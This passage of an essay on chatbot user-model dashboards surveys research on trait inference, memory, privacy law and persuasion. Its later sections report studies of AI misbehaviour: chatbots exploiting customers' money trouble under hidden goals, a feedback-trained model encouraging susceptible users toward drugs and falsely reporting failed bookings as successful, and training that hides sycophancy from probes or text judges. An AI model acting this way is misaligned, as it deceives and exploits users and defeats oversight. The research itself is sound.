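Together, the participants raised both sides of the dispute. A dashboard reveals profiling that already happens. Removing it would not stop a chatbot from treating a woman as a man, and she would be less likely to notice. But the dashboard also relies on a probe that turns activations, which the software normally discards without anyone looking at them, into a label such as "low income". A company can store, search or sell that label, a court can demand it, and a colleague can read it over the user's shoulder.

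How much harm the label adds depends partly on how easily someone could get the same information without it.

### What models infer from ordinary text

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits, including location, income and sex. One user had complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 inferred that the user came from Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. The best model's first guess was right 85 percent of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95 percent of the time. It cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time. The models could still make many of the inferences after software had anonymised the comments, because they also used regional phrases and context.

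The 85 percent figure measures how often a model agreed with a careful human reader, on traits that a human reader could find. The Reddit users never told the researchers who they were, so the researchers read the profiles and recorded the traits they could work out, sometimes with the help of a search engine and forum names that the models didn't see. They recorded 311 labels for sex but only 53 for income, so they could not work out the user's income from about nine in ten profiles.

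Later studies compared the models' guesses with what people reported about themselves. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave two OpenAI models only the usernames of 1,384 people on X who had answered a survey in 2018. The models looked up the accounts themselves. With the prompt that worked most consistently, GPT-4o was right about social class for 88 percent of users, and o3 was right about age for 90 percent.

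A program that always answered "middle" for social class and "adult" for age might have done about as well on those two tests, because three of the survey's five classes counted as "middle" and one of the four age groups ran from 25 to 64. Gender is a better test, because about 55 percent of the original survey sample were women. Both models got it right for 78 to 79 percent of users. Political orientation, which had three categories, was harder. GPT-4o got it right for 59 percent of users and o3 for 42 percent. The study did not compare the models with human guessers.

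*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) compares people with models, using advertisements that volunteers were shown rather than text they wrote. A browser plug-in had recorded about 435,000 advertisements that Facebook showed to 891 Australian volunteers. Six people and several models guessed the volunteers' traits from the advertisements in 100 browsing sessions. The table gives the average percentage of right guesses for the six people and the percentage for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models.

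| Trait (number of categories) | Random guessing | Six people | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 50 | 74 | 75 |
| Age (7) | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Education (4) | 25 | 34 | 51 |
| Employment (5) | 20 | 38 | 53 |
| Party preference (5) | 20 | 25 | 31 |
| Income (12) | 8 | 9 | 8 |

With only 100 sessions, the six-point lead on party preference could be due to chance, but the leads on education and employment are probably real. Neither the people nor the model could tell anyone's income. The comparison isn't quite even, since the people looked at pictures of the advertisements while the model read text descriptions.

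An older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also read each volunteer's whole history. It got gender right for 75 percent of volunteers and party preference for 40 percent. The researchers compared these results with guesses based on the Australian census. Always guessing the more common sex in the census was right for only 36 percent of the volunteers, so always guessing the other sex would have been right for 64 percent. The model beat that by 11 percentage points, which is useful to an advertiser but leaves much uncertainty about any one person.

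The most relevant test for chatbots, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), used real ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama-3.3-70B to infer users' demographics from the rest. Weighted by group size, its F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, well above those from always choosing the largest group. The first 5 percent of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender. Place names may have raised the country score, because the methods section describes the name detector as part of a separate count of disclosures rather than part of the filter.

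The errors followed stereotypes. The model treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It classified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistanis as people from elsewhere, often the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella conclude that such profiling harms people who fit the stereotypes by exposing them and harms those who don't by misdescribing them. Showing users their profiles would help the second group most, since a woman classified as a man can't object to the error unless she sees it.

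The researchers also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian volunteers. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while chatbot conversations revealed more about age, education and voting preference. Chatbot transcripts are therefore at least comparable to the records that online advertising already relies on, and they contain different information.

A company can label its users by having a language model read their transcripts, without access to activations. Pseudonyms don't offer users much protection either, since *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) concludes that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to each other and to real identities at scale. A dashboard's probes reduce the computation needed for labeling. With LLaMa2Chat-13B, one reading takes 5,120 multiplications on numbers that the chatbot has already computed, so a company could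 label every message from every user with very little extra computation.

### Pages that already show people their profiles

Advertising companies have let people see parts of their profiles for more than a decade. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, a 2019 Pew Research Center report, describes a survey in which American Facebook users opened the pages where Facebook lists their ad preferences. Of these users, 74 percent had not known the list existed, which suggests that most people don't find such a page unless someone directs them to it. After reading it, 59 percent said it described them very or somewhat accurately, 27 percent said it did not, and 51 percent were uncomfortable that Facebook had compiled it.

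An accurate page can also leave out what matters. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Datta, Tschantz and Datta sent simulated web users to sites about substance abuse. Google then showed them different ads, including some for a rehabilitation centre, but its ad settings page did not change. A dashboard that displays age and gender could fail in the same way if the chatbot's answer depends on an assumption that nobody has trained a probe to detect.

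Chatbots now have memory pages. On ChatGPT's, users can read, change or delete short notes about themselves, which the software supplies to the model in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from volunteers who had used their legal right to request their data from OpenAI. The user's message contained a request such as "remember" or "note that" in only 4 percent of cases. The system saved the other 96 percent without being asked, although a search for set phrases will have missed some requests.

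OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless asked. GPT-4o sorted the notes and classified 28 percent as containing personal data and 7 percent as containing data in the categories that European law protects most strictly, mainly health. Just over half described the user's feelings, wishes or beliefs, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. These shares are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 74 percent of the time on the two legal categories. Dash and colleagues found that 84 percent of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had written.

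In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited the memories of five services in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal facts each, worked the facts into ordinary conversations, and deleted the chat histories but not the memories. They compared what the memory pages showed with what the chatbots revealed when asked about one fact at a time. They then deleted the memories too, waited 48 hours and asked again. The first two columns are percentages of facts, and the last two are percentages of answers, because the researchers asked about each fact several times.

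| Service | Facts shown on the memory page | Facts revealed by specific questions | Answers revealing the fact, memory kept | Answers revealing the fact, everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40 | 71 | 35 | 27 |
| Gemini | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 35 | 25 | 24 |
| Claude | 25 | 25 | 10 | 1 |
| Replika | 39 | 48 | 26 | 13 |

On average, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more than the page did. Deletion worked almost completely for Gemini and Claude in this test and hardly at all for Copilot. When the researchers repeated the experiment with text containing phrases such as "remember this", all five services revealed at least some facts after deletion.

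Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, especially for traits with few possible values, but others are hard to explain that way. After deletion, ChatGPT still mentioned an invented person's ulcerative colitis and work visa approval. Jarin and colleagues also found that Gemini, which could send emails on its own, disclosed stored facts to an outside recipient in 32 percent of tests. If a service saved a dashboard's readings in the same memory, the readings could leak in the same ways.

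### How a memory differs from a reading

A memory page and a dashboard can look alike, and both might show the word "vegetarian". The memory entry is a sentence that the software stores between conversations and adds to the model's input. The user can check it against what she wrote, and if she deletes it and the deletion works, the model no longer receives it. The dashboard's readings come from a probe, which computes each one afresh, so a reading can concern something the user never mentioned and no file contains.

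Deleting a memory therefore doesn't remove the assumption behind it if the model can form it again. If a user deletes the entry "has two young children" and then asks for a quick dinner that works with a high chair, the activations may represent her as a parent again within that one message. Conversely, correcting a reading with a slider changes how the chatbot answers now, but the next conversation starts without the correction unless the service saves it.

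People also judge facts that a system extracts from their messages differently from conclusions that it draws from those facts. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* They built a tool that used a language model to draw conclusions from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who then rated 215 of the conclusions. The tool worked only from text, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT itself had concluded. Participants called 77 percent of the conclusions accurate and were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion.

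Participants' average comfort was only 1.7 for conclusions they found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.2 for those they found intrusive but unsurprising. Some objections concerned the purpose of the original message. For example, one participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Each conclusion linked to the messages behind it, and participants used these links to work out what had gone wrong. TalkTuner's percentages have no such links, and a probe can't easily provide them, although deleting words from a message and checking how the probe's reading changes would be a rough substitute.

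### Age prediction, advertising and a bankruptcy

Some services already act on inferred traits. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. According to its announcement, the software uses signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and when the user is active, and accounts that seem to belong to minors get a more restricted version. An adult misclassified as a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to an outside verification company. Jarin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, so an error rate of 1 percent would put nine million people in the wrong group.

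Advertising gives companies another reason to infer users' traits. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its chatbot to choose advertisements and other content in most countries. OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and said that advertisers would not see conversations and that users could switch off personalisation. By May 2026, OpenAI had introduced personalised advertisements based on the context of a conversation, according to Monteiro and colleagues.

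Three TalkTuner participants had feared this in 2024, and their fear proved justified. Monteiro's participants were likewise less comfortable with outside parties using the chatbot's conclusions about them. Their average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 when the chatbot company used a conclusion to improve its answers, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the participants' behalf. Several reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the chatbot company but not with the others.

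A promise about data also depends on who owns the company. Character.AI, a companion service once worth over a billion dollars, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported. People had used it for romance, role play and confessions. In November, TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. When Character.AI announced the result, it said user data would move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

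If the service had stored readings such as "lonely" or "low income" beside each chat, the buyer would presumably have received those too. Without them, the buyer has no ready-made list but can still produce similar labels from the chats, so users gain little protection. In the exception for minors, however, a stored age does protect people, because the company can hold back minors' data only if it has a record or an estimate of who they are.

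### What the law says about inferred traits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A trait that a company infers and links to someone's account normally fits this definition. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examiner's comments on a candidate's script, the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments count as personal data if they relate to a person by their content, purpose or effect. The opinion doesn't have to be right, so a stored reading of "under 18: 75 percent" is personal data about the teacher who writes in slang, even though she is 45.

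She can therefore ask the company for a copy of it and ask the company to correct it. But the court noted in *Nowak* that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so a candidate can't "correct" her wrong answers after the exam, because they accurately record what she knew. A chatbot company could similarly argue that its reading accurately records what the chatbot assumed. The teacher would have a stronger case if the company used the reading as a fact about her, for instance to restrict her account.

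The GDPR generally prohibits processing that reveals certain traits, including ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Age, gender and income are not on the list. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the prohibition also covers data that reveal such a trait indirectly, in a case where publishing a spouse's name could reveal sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company intended to obtain it. A gauge for religion or sexual orientation would therefore need an exception even if it were often wrong.

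California's privacy act is more explicit, defining personal information to include inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer's characteristics, preferences or attitudes. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers who ask for their data are entitled to inferences the business generated internally, with some protection for trade secrets. Consumers can also ask for corrections. The right to deletion is narrower, because it covers information that the business collected "from the consumer", which arguably excludes the business's own inferences.

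Californians can tell a business to limit its use of data about sensitive traits, but only if the business handles that data to infer characteristics about a consumer. A chatbot that answers a question about Ramadan might fall outside the rule, but running a probe for religion on the same message, to show the result on a dashboard, is an attempt to infer a characteristic. A company that adds the dashboard to make its chatbot more transparent therefore takes on a duty it might otherwise have avoided.

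### Does a passing activation count?

Under the GDPR, "processing" means any operation on personal data, with no minimum duration, so computing a reply from a user's message is processing even if the activations last a fraction of a second. It is less clear whether the activations themselves are personal data, for example about the user's age, and no court appears to have decided this.

The best argument that activations are personal data comes from a related dispute about trained models. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model counts as personal data if someone can extract information about identifiable people from it by reasonable means. The paper applies this test whatever the information's format, and even if the information is inaccurate. Both points apply at least as well to activations, which come from the words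 of one user with an account. California's legislature took a similar view of formats in a 2024 amendment, under which personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it.

Opponents of the argument include Hamburg's data protection authority, which holds that language models don't store personal data. Even if nobody reads an activation, the chatbot may use the information about age in it to choose its answer, and under *Nowak*, personal data includes information that relates to a person by its effect. It therefore seems too generous to the company to say that the activation contains no information about age in any useful sense until a probe extracts it.

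Whether activations count as personal data matters less in practice than it seems to. A user who requests her data can receive only what still exists, and the GDPR's preamble says companies should not keep personal data solely to answer possible requests. So even if activations count, she would usually get nothing. Once the company stores a reading, her rights apply to it.

Claims that this information is "transient" also need checking, because services often keep internal results between a user's messages to avoid processing the whole conversation again. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that compress part of the conversation into a fixed-size state and carry it forward. Using text by invented authors, they could predict the writer's age, sex, relationship status and education better than chance from a tiny sample of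 the numbers in that state. A service that keeps such a state overnight is storing information about the user, whether or not it has a dashboard, and should protect the state as carefully as the transcript.

### A right to reasonable inferences

These rights mostly let people find and correct what a company has inferred, but do little to make the company justify the inference. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that European law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data, with weaker protection than the data people provide. They proposed a new right covering hard-to-verify inferences that invade privacy or damage reputations and that companies use for important decisions.

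Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, people could challenge inferences they considered unreasonable. The proposal has not become law in this form.

The test is still useful for a user model. Age is relevant when a chatbot decides how to discuss alcohol but not when it converts miles to kilometres. Gender might be relevant to advice on clothes, but readings of it from real conversations have been only modestly better than guessing, so they would have difficulty meeting the reliability requirement. A wealth estimate used to hide a direct flight from a user would probably fail on relevance as well.

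The proposal fits chatbots imperfectly because it assumes that a company decides to draw an inference. LLaMa2Chat learned in training to do something like estimating its users' income, without anyone at Meta deciding that it should. Its developers could truthfully say that they had no method to justify. A regulator could respond by requiring them to test for such effects, for example by comparing answers to users who differ in one trait, rather than wait for them to install a probe voluntarily.

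### Design choices and what they cost

A designer can keep the panel closed by default and run the probes only when the user opens it. Most conversations would then produce no labels, so there would be none for others to read over the user's shoulder. But users would have to suspect a problem before they looked, and the panel could no longer warn them of a sudden change. Experience with ad-preference pages suggests that many users would never open the panel.

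The service can also discard each reading as soon as it has shown it, which keeps readings out of data breaches, lawsuits and bankruptcy sales. This protection is limited if the service keeps the transcript, because anyone with the transcript and the model can compute the reading again. Discarding readings also makes it harder for the company to check whether its chatbot treats people fairly, for example whether users it classified as women got shorter answers. Saving totals for large groups of users would still allow some of these checks. If the user agrees, her own corrections are worth keeping as ordinary memory entries that she can read and delete.

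Leaving sensitive traits off the panel reduces legal risk, but the chatbot can still use them, as it can a hidden estimate of skill. Similarly, in 2022 Meta removed the options that let advertisers target people by political beliefs, religion, sexual orientation or health causes. In the Australian data, collected between 2021 and 2023, a language model could still guess party preference correctly from the advertisements about twice as often as random draws from the election results. A better compromise is to cover sensitive readings until users tap on them, and to let users switch off the probes that produce them.

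Blocking the use of a trait is the strongest measure. It would make the label unnecessary if it worked reliably, but the experiments with film recommendations had mixed results. To check that a block works, the company also has to know the trait for at least some users. It is better to get this information from volunteers who state their ethnicity or religion for a test than from a probe that infers it for everyone.

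The systems that select advertisements should not have access to the readings. Users were much less comfortable with advertisers than with the chatbot company, and a panel that sends readings to a marketing database would justify the fears of TalkTuner's participants. The software can prevent this by sending the readings only to the user's screen and giving no other service permission to request them. This is more reliable than a written promise, which is easier to make but which a new owner can rewrite.

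## Manipulation: persuasion trials and training experiments

A company that keeps a dashboard's readings out of its advertising systems can still use the chatbot to take advantage of people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated airline customer who can have either a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. She mentions that she is very short of money and asks the company's chatbot which to choose. With no instructions about vouchers, the chatbot recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When given hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now". This is manipulation on a common definition, because it bypasses the customer's rational agency by presenting her lack of money as a reason to take the less valuable option.

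In that example, a company exploits what the chatbot knows about the user. A chatbot can also learn in training to exploit its model of the user without anyone intending it. A dashboard's display can mislead people about what the chatbot is doing, and users can misuse the controls.

### What personal information adds to persuasion

Displaying a chatbot's user model can't do much to protect a person from persuasion if knowing her hardly makes the chatbot more persuasive. Early results suggested that knowing her makes it much more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT could write effective marketing, political appeals and health advice matched to people's personality or politics.

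*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested personalisation in live debates. The study randomly assigned 900 people to debate either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

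With the personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2 percent compared with a human opponent who had none (95 percent confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7). Without it, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 percent, which could be chance. The 81.2 percent combines the effect of facing GPT-4 instead of a human with the effect of the personal information. Dividing the first odds ratio by the second (1.812 / 1.219, or about 1.49) isolates the effect of the personal information, an increase of about 49 percent.

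Because of a calculation error, the original article reported this increase as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.07 and a confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent. So the experiment doesn't establish that personal information helped GPT-4, but it doesn't rule out a large benefit.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study and gives a more precise estimate. In its three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Some participants talked to a model that was given their initial opinion and their reasons for it, or that had been further trained on such data together with nine demographic and political details. The table compares the average gain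 in persuasion from personal information with other gains in the same experiments, in points on a 100-point agreement scale.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, not just "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
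| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Personal information did make the models more persuasive, but by no more than one point with any method. The 0.43-point gain is about a twentieth of the 8.34 points by which the models moved opinions with only the basic instruction to be persuasive.

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. After the correction, the debate experiment is compatible with a small effect, because its two GPT-4 groups had only 150 debates each. Personalisation may also have had a larger effect in the debates because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage. That left little room for evidence, so choosing the right argument for the person may have mattered more. An experiment that varied both message length and personal information could test this. *Scaling language model size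 yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* also raises the possibility that personalisation adds more in a dialogue than in a single message, but the gain was small in the British experiments, which used dialogues.

Personalising a message with wrong information about the reader can make it less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies. Messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly personalised messages did better than generic ones in only one. Since chatbots often misjudge users from ordinary conversations, some attempts at targeting will probably backfire.

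Volume of information seems to be a greater advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. A panel showing age and gender would not reveal this advantage. Links to sources might help more, particularly because the changes that made models more persuasive in the 2025 experiments also made their claims less accurate.

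These averages don't rule out serious harm to a few people. If personal information added 20 points for the most susceptible 2 percent of users and nothing for everyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, close to the 0.43 that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. There is no evidence that their effect was distributed this way. A chatbot also has less to exploit in most political opinions than in a customer's fear that she won't be able to pay her rent.

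Studies of a single conversation can miss other effects. In *Tailored to you*, by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice every day for five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a survey, and a third's had neither. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it came mainly from repeated use. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information, in ways that depended on the method. Effects on sharing matter for manipulation because a chatbot with a hidden goal can exploit what people tell it.

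### Companies with hidden goals

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 15 models with 540 everyday decisions, each between two options. They recorded which option a model recommended on its own, then wrote hidden instructions that made the other option its goal. In each message the customer disclosed either a difficulty, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". A reply counted as exploitative if it used the disclosure as a reason or as pressure to choose the company's option. The measure of targeting is

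targeting = (rise in exploitation for vulnerable customers) − (rise for the others)

where each rise is the difference that the hidden goal makes. If the goal raises exploitation from 2 to 20 percent for customers short of money and from 1 to 9 percent for the others, targeting is 18 − 8 = 10 points. Subtracting the second rise removes the effect of simply being pushier with everyone.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. When the goal was stated plainly, the nine open models showed targeting of 10.4 points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. The models exploited customers' lack of knowledge slightly less than their expertise. One recent OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1 percent of replies, so developers can evidently prevent most of this behaviour.

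The customers were invented and sent only one message each, so the experiment shows only what chatbots write. For effects on people, Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised participants' odds of choosing an inferior option five- to eightfold. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful. This is much stronger evidence of danger than the political trials provide, and the situation is closer to shopping or banking.

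A dashboard could have displayed "short of money" to the airline customer, which was correct, but she had just told the chatbot that herself. She didn't know the company's goal, which is a sentence in the chatbot's instructions that anyone with access can read without a probe. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register such goals. A line beside the chat that says "This assistant is promoting vouchers" would help her more than any reading of her income.

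A user model is more revealing when the user hasn't disclosed the important fact. In his 2025 Atlantic article *What AI Thinks It Knows About You*, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain gives the example of a car dealership's chatbot that, after chatting with a buyer, may have a firm and accurate idea of how much she is ready to spend (quoted in Weaver, *Inside the Black Box*, 2025). Zittrain writes that "we could ask or demand" that companies share what their models "believe" about users and let users correct it. The Berkman Klein Center's *what ai thinks it knows about you* (2025) quotes a further suggestion, that people could insist to the model that it "believe" something different.

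A buyer who saw "ready to spend: $38,000" would learn that she had weakened her bargaining position. She could move the slider down to understate her budget, as she might with a human salesperson. The proposal is good for this case, but the dealership has a strong incentive not to adopt it voluntarily. Even a correct budget figure doesn't show her whether the chatbot is using it to find her a suitable car or to raise the price.

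Some inputs are even harder for users to notice. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot received these measurements in half of the conversations. Before participants knew this, they rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the data and 12 of 46 without it.

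In the conversations with data, the chatbot also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it, which may explain some of the effect. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were so few participants. The most useful finding for designers is that one participant, after the researchers disclosed the sensing, knew that the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Wei and colleagues recommend a permanent indicator that shows when such data reach the chatbot, rather than an uncertain guess at the user's emotions. They also recommend letting users switch off both the data and the instructions that use them.

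### Learning whom to exploit

Training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make it manipulative even if no company instructs it to be, because some users give a thumbs-up to answers that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

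In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when the minority was only 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. The users' background descriptions included hints about who was gullible or dependent, but the result held without those hints.

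In another setting the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't catch the selective therapist, which scored the same after training with 2 percent susceptible users as it had before. The users were simulated, so nobody knows how often real ratings would produce such behaviour. Still, the mechanism needs only a few users who reward harmful answers and some cue that identifies them, and both are plausible. Jiang and colleagues' 2026 experiment, which used much newer models, shows that a company's instruction can produce targeting without such training.

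It is unclear whether a dashboard would have revealed the behaviour to the people it harmed. The trained chatbot must have distinguished susceptible users somehow, so a probe could probably have learned to do the same. TalkTuner's four gauges would not have shown it because none measures dependence on the chatbot. Chen and colleagues call for a more detailed user model and safety-relevant features.

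Even a panel that displays the right trait might not help. A user who wants encouragement to take drugs, and gets it from a chatbot she depends on, may not care that the panel shows "easily influenced: high". She might learn more from seeing what the same chatbot advises someone less dependent. TalkTuner's controls could show this comparison if they covered this trait. The booking fraud needs a simpler remedy, which is to show users when a tool has failed.

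### Displays that reassure or mislead

The company that runs a chatbot usually decides what its dashboard displays. The car dealership could show "values comfort" and leave out "will pay extra for leather seats", and the panel would still contain only true statements. It could also set a high threshold for warnings or pick friendly labels. At a 2025 workshop that Weaver describes, participants worried that interfaces often simplify complex systems in ways that obscure them.

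A gauge labelled "no pressure detected" would be wrong more often for vulnerable users, who most need protection. Jiang and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell exploitative sales pressure from ordinary sales talk. When the customer had disclosed a vulnerability, the classifiers missed 15 to 29 percent of exploitative replies from open models, depending on the vulnerability, compared with 8 to 16 percent when she had disclosed the opposite. A likely reason is that sympathetic and exploitative replies contain many of the same words.

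The value of such a gauge depends on what users would notice without it. Suppose 30 of every 100 exploited customers would have become suspicious on their own, and that a reassuring light removes all suspicion. A gauge that catches 75 of the 100 then leaves customers better off overall, even though the other 25 are less careful than before. If the company sets the threshold so high that the gauge catches only 10, customers would be better off without it. Earlier experiments suggest that false signals affect people's judgement only slightly, so 30 percent is a pessimistic break-even point, but it is a sensible minimum standard for a display that mainly reassures users.

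An independent display would avoid the conflict of interest. A browser extension could run classifiers like these on the conversation without the company's permission. The classifiers were 79 percent accurate when given only the reply and 83 percent accurate when also given the customer's message, on a balanced set where guessing would be 50 percent accurate. Language models that judged the replies without special training averaged at most 62 percent.

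The classifiers were much worse at telling whether pressure came from a company's hidden goal or from the model itself. When the chatbot had instructions to conceal its goal and sound neutral, the better type of classifier ranked a goal-driven reply above one that wasn't goal-driven only 53 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training on several ways of hiding the goal raised this to 84 percent for commercial models. An outside display could therefore warn "this reply uses your situation to push an option", but it would need better evidence to blame the company.

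### When developers train against the reading

A company may sincerely want its chatbot to score lower on a sycophancy gauge, and the obvious method is to penalise high readings during training. This could lower the readings by making the chatbot flatter less, or by making it represent flattery in a form that the gauge's probe doesn't detect.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. A probe for flattery reads the first, while the model's later layers flatter the user whenever the two add up to 1. Before training, a flattering reply has the activation (1, 0), so the probe reads 1. After training, it has the activation (0, 1), so the probe reads 0 even though the sum is still 1 and the model still flatters the user. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room for such a shift. Training doesn't have to cause this shift, and presumably does so less often when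 real improvement is easy.

The same thing can happen even if the probe isn't used in training. Suppose a company builds 100 versions of its chatbot. Ten flatter users less, and another ten merely represent flattery differently, so the probe gives all twenty a low reading. If the company releases a version with a low reading, there is only a 50% chance that it is less sycophantic.

Williams and colleagues found this kind of failure with a judge that reads text instead of activations. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Users would find this manipulation harder to recognise than the false claims. In other settings,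 filtering did reduce harm.

Adding standard safety data to training improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. The scores therefore overstated how much safer the models had become.

These results come from a judge that reads text, so they don't show how quickly training would defeat a probe that reads activations. They still justify keeping the displayed probe out of training and out of the choice between model versions. If the company wants to reduce sycophancy, it can train on examples of better answers and use the probe afterwards as a check. It should also train a new probe on the finished model and test whether answers still change when the user states an opinion. If the original probe's sycophancy reading has fallen but the answers are as flattering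 as before, that probe has stopped working.

### The essay's two adversarial worries

Viégas and Wattenberg worry that a malicious user could watch the readings to learn faster how to get something harmful out of the chatbot. They say the benefits seem to outweigh this risk, and compare the readings to a speedometer, which may tempt drivers to see how fast a car can go but is still worth having for safety. They acknowledge that the question needs more study.

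The reply is reasonable for readings of age or invented citations, which offer little help to an attacker. It is weaker for a gauge that shows how close the chatbot is to ignoring its safety training, because the user who benefits from that gauge is often not the person at risk. Designers could show such readings only to safety staff and still show users the others. Controls are riskier than readings because some people could use them to weaken a chatbot's safeguards, so designers should offer the public only controls they have tested for this risk.

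The other worry is that the chatbot itself might try to harm people, and might learn to fool whatever extracts the reading or trick users into telling it what the display shows. Viégas and Wattenberg reply that a readout gives people an advantage, because it shows them information about the system's internal state that the system may not easily be able to use. If that advantage is important, they suggest protecting it with social norms, such as not telling a robot its own emotions. Both replies appear almost unchanged in the 2025 version.

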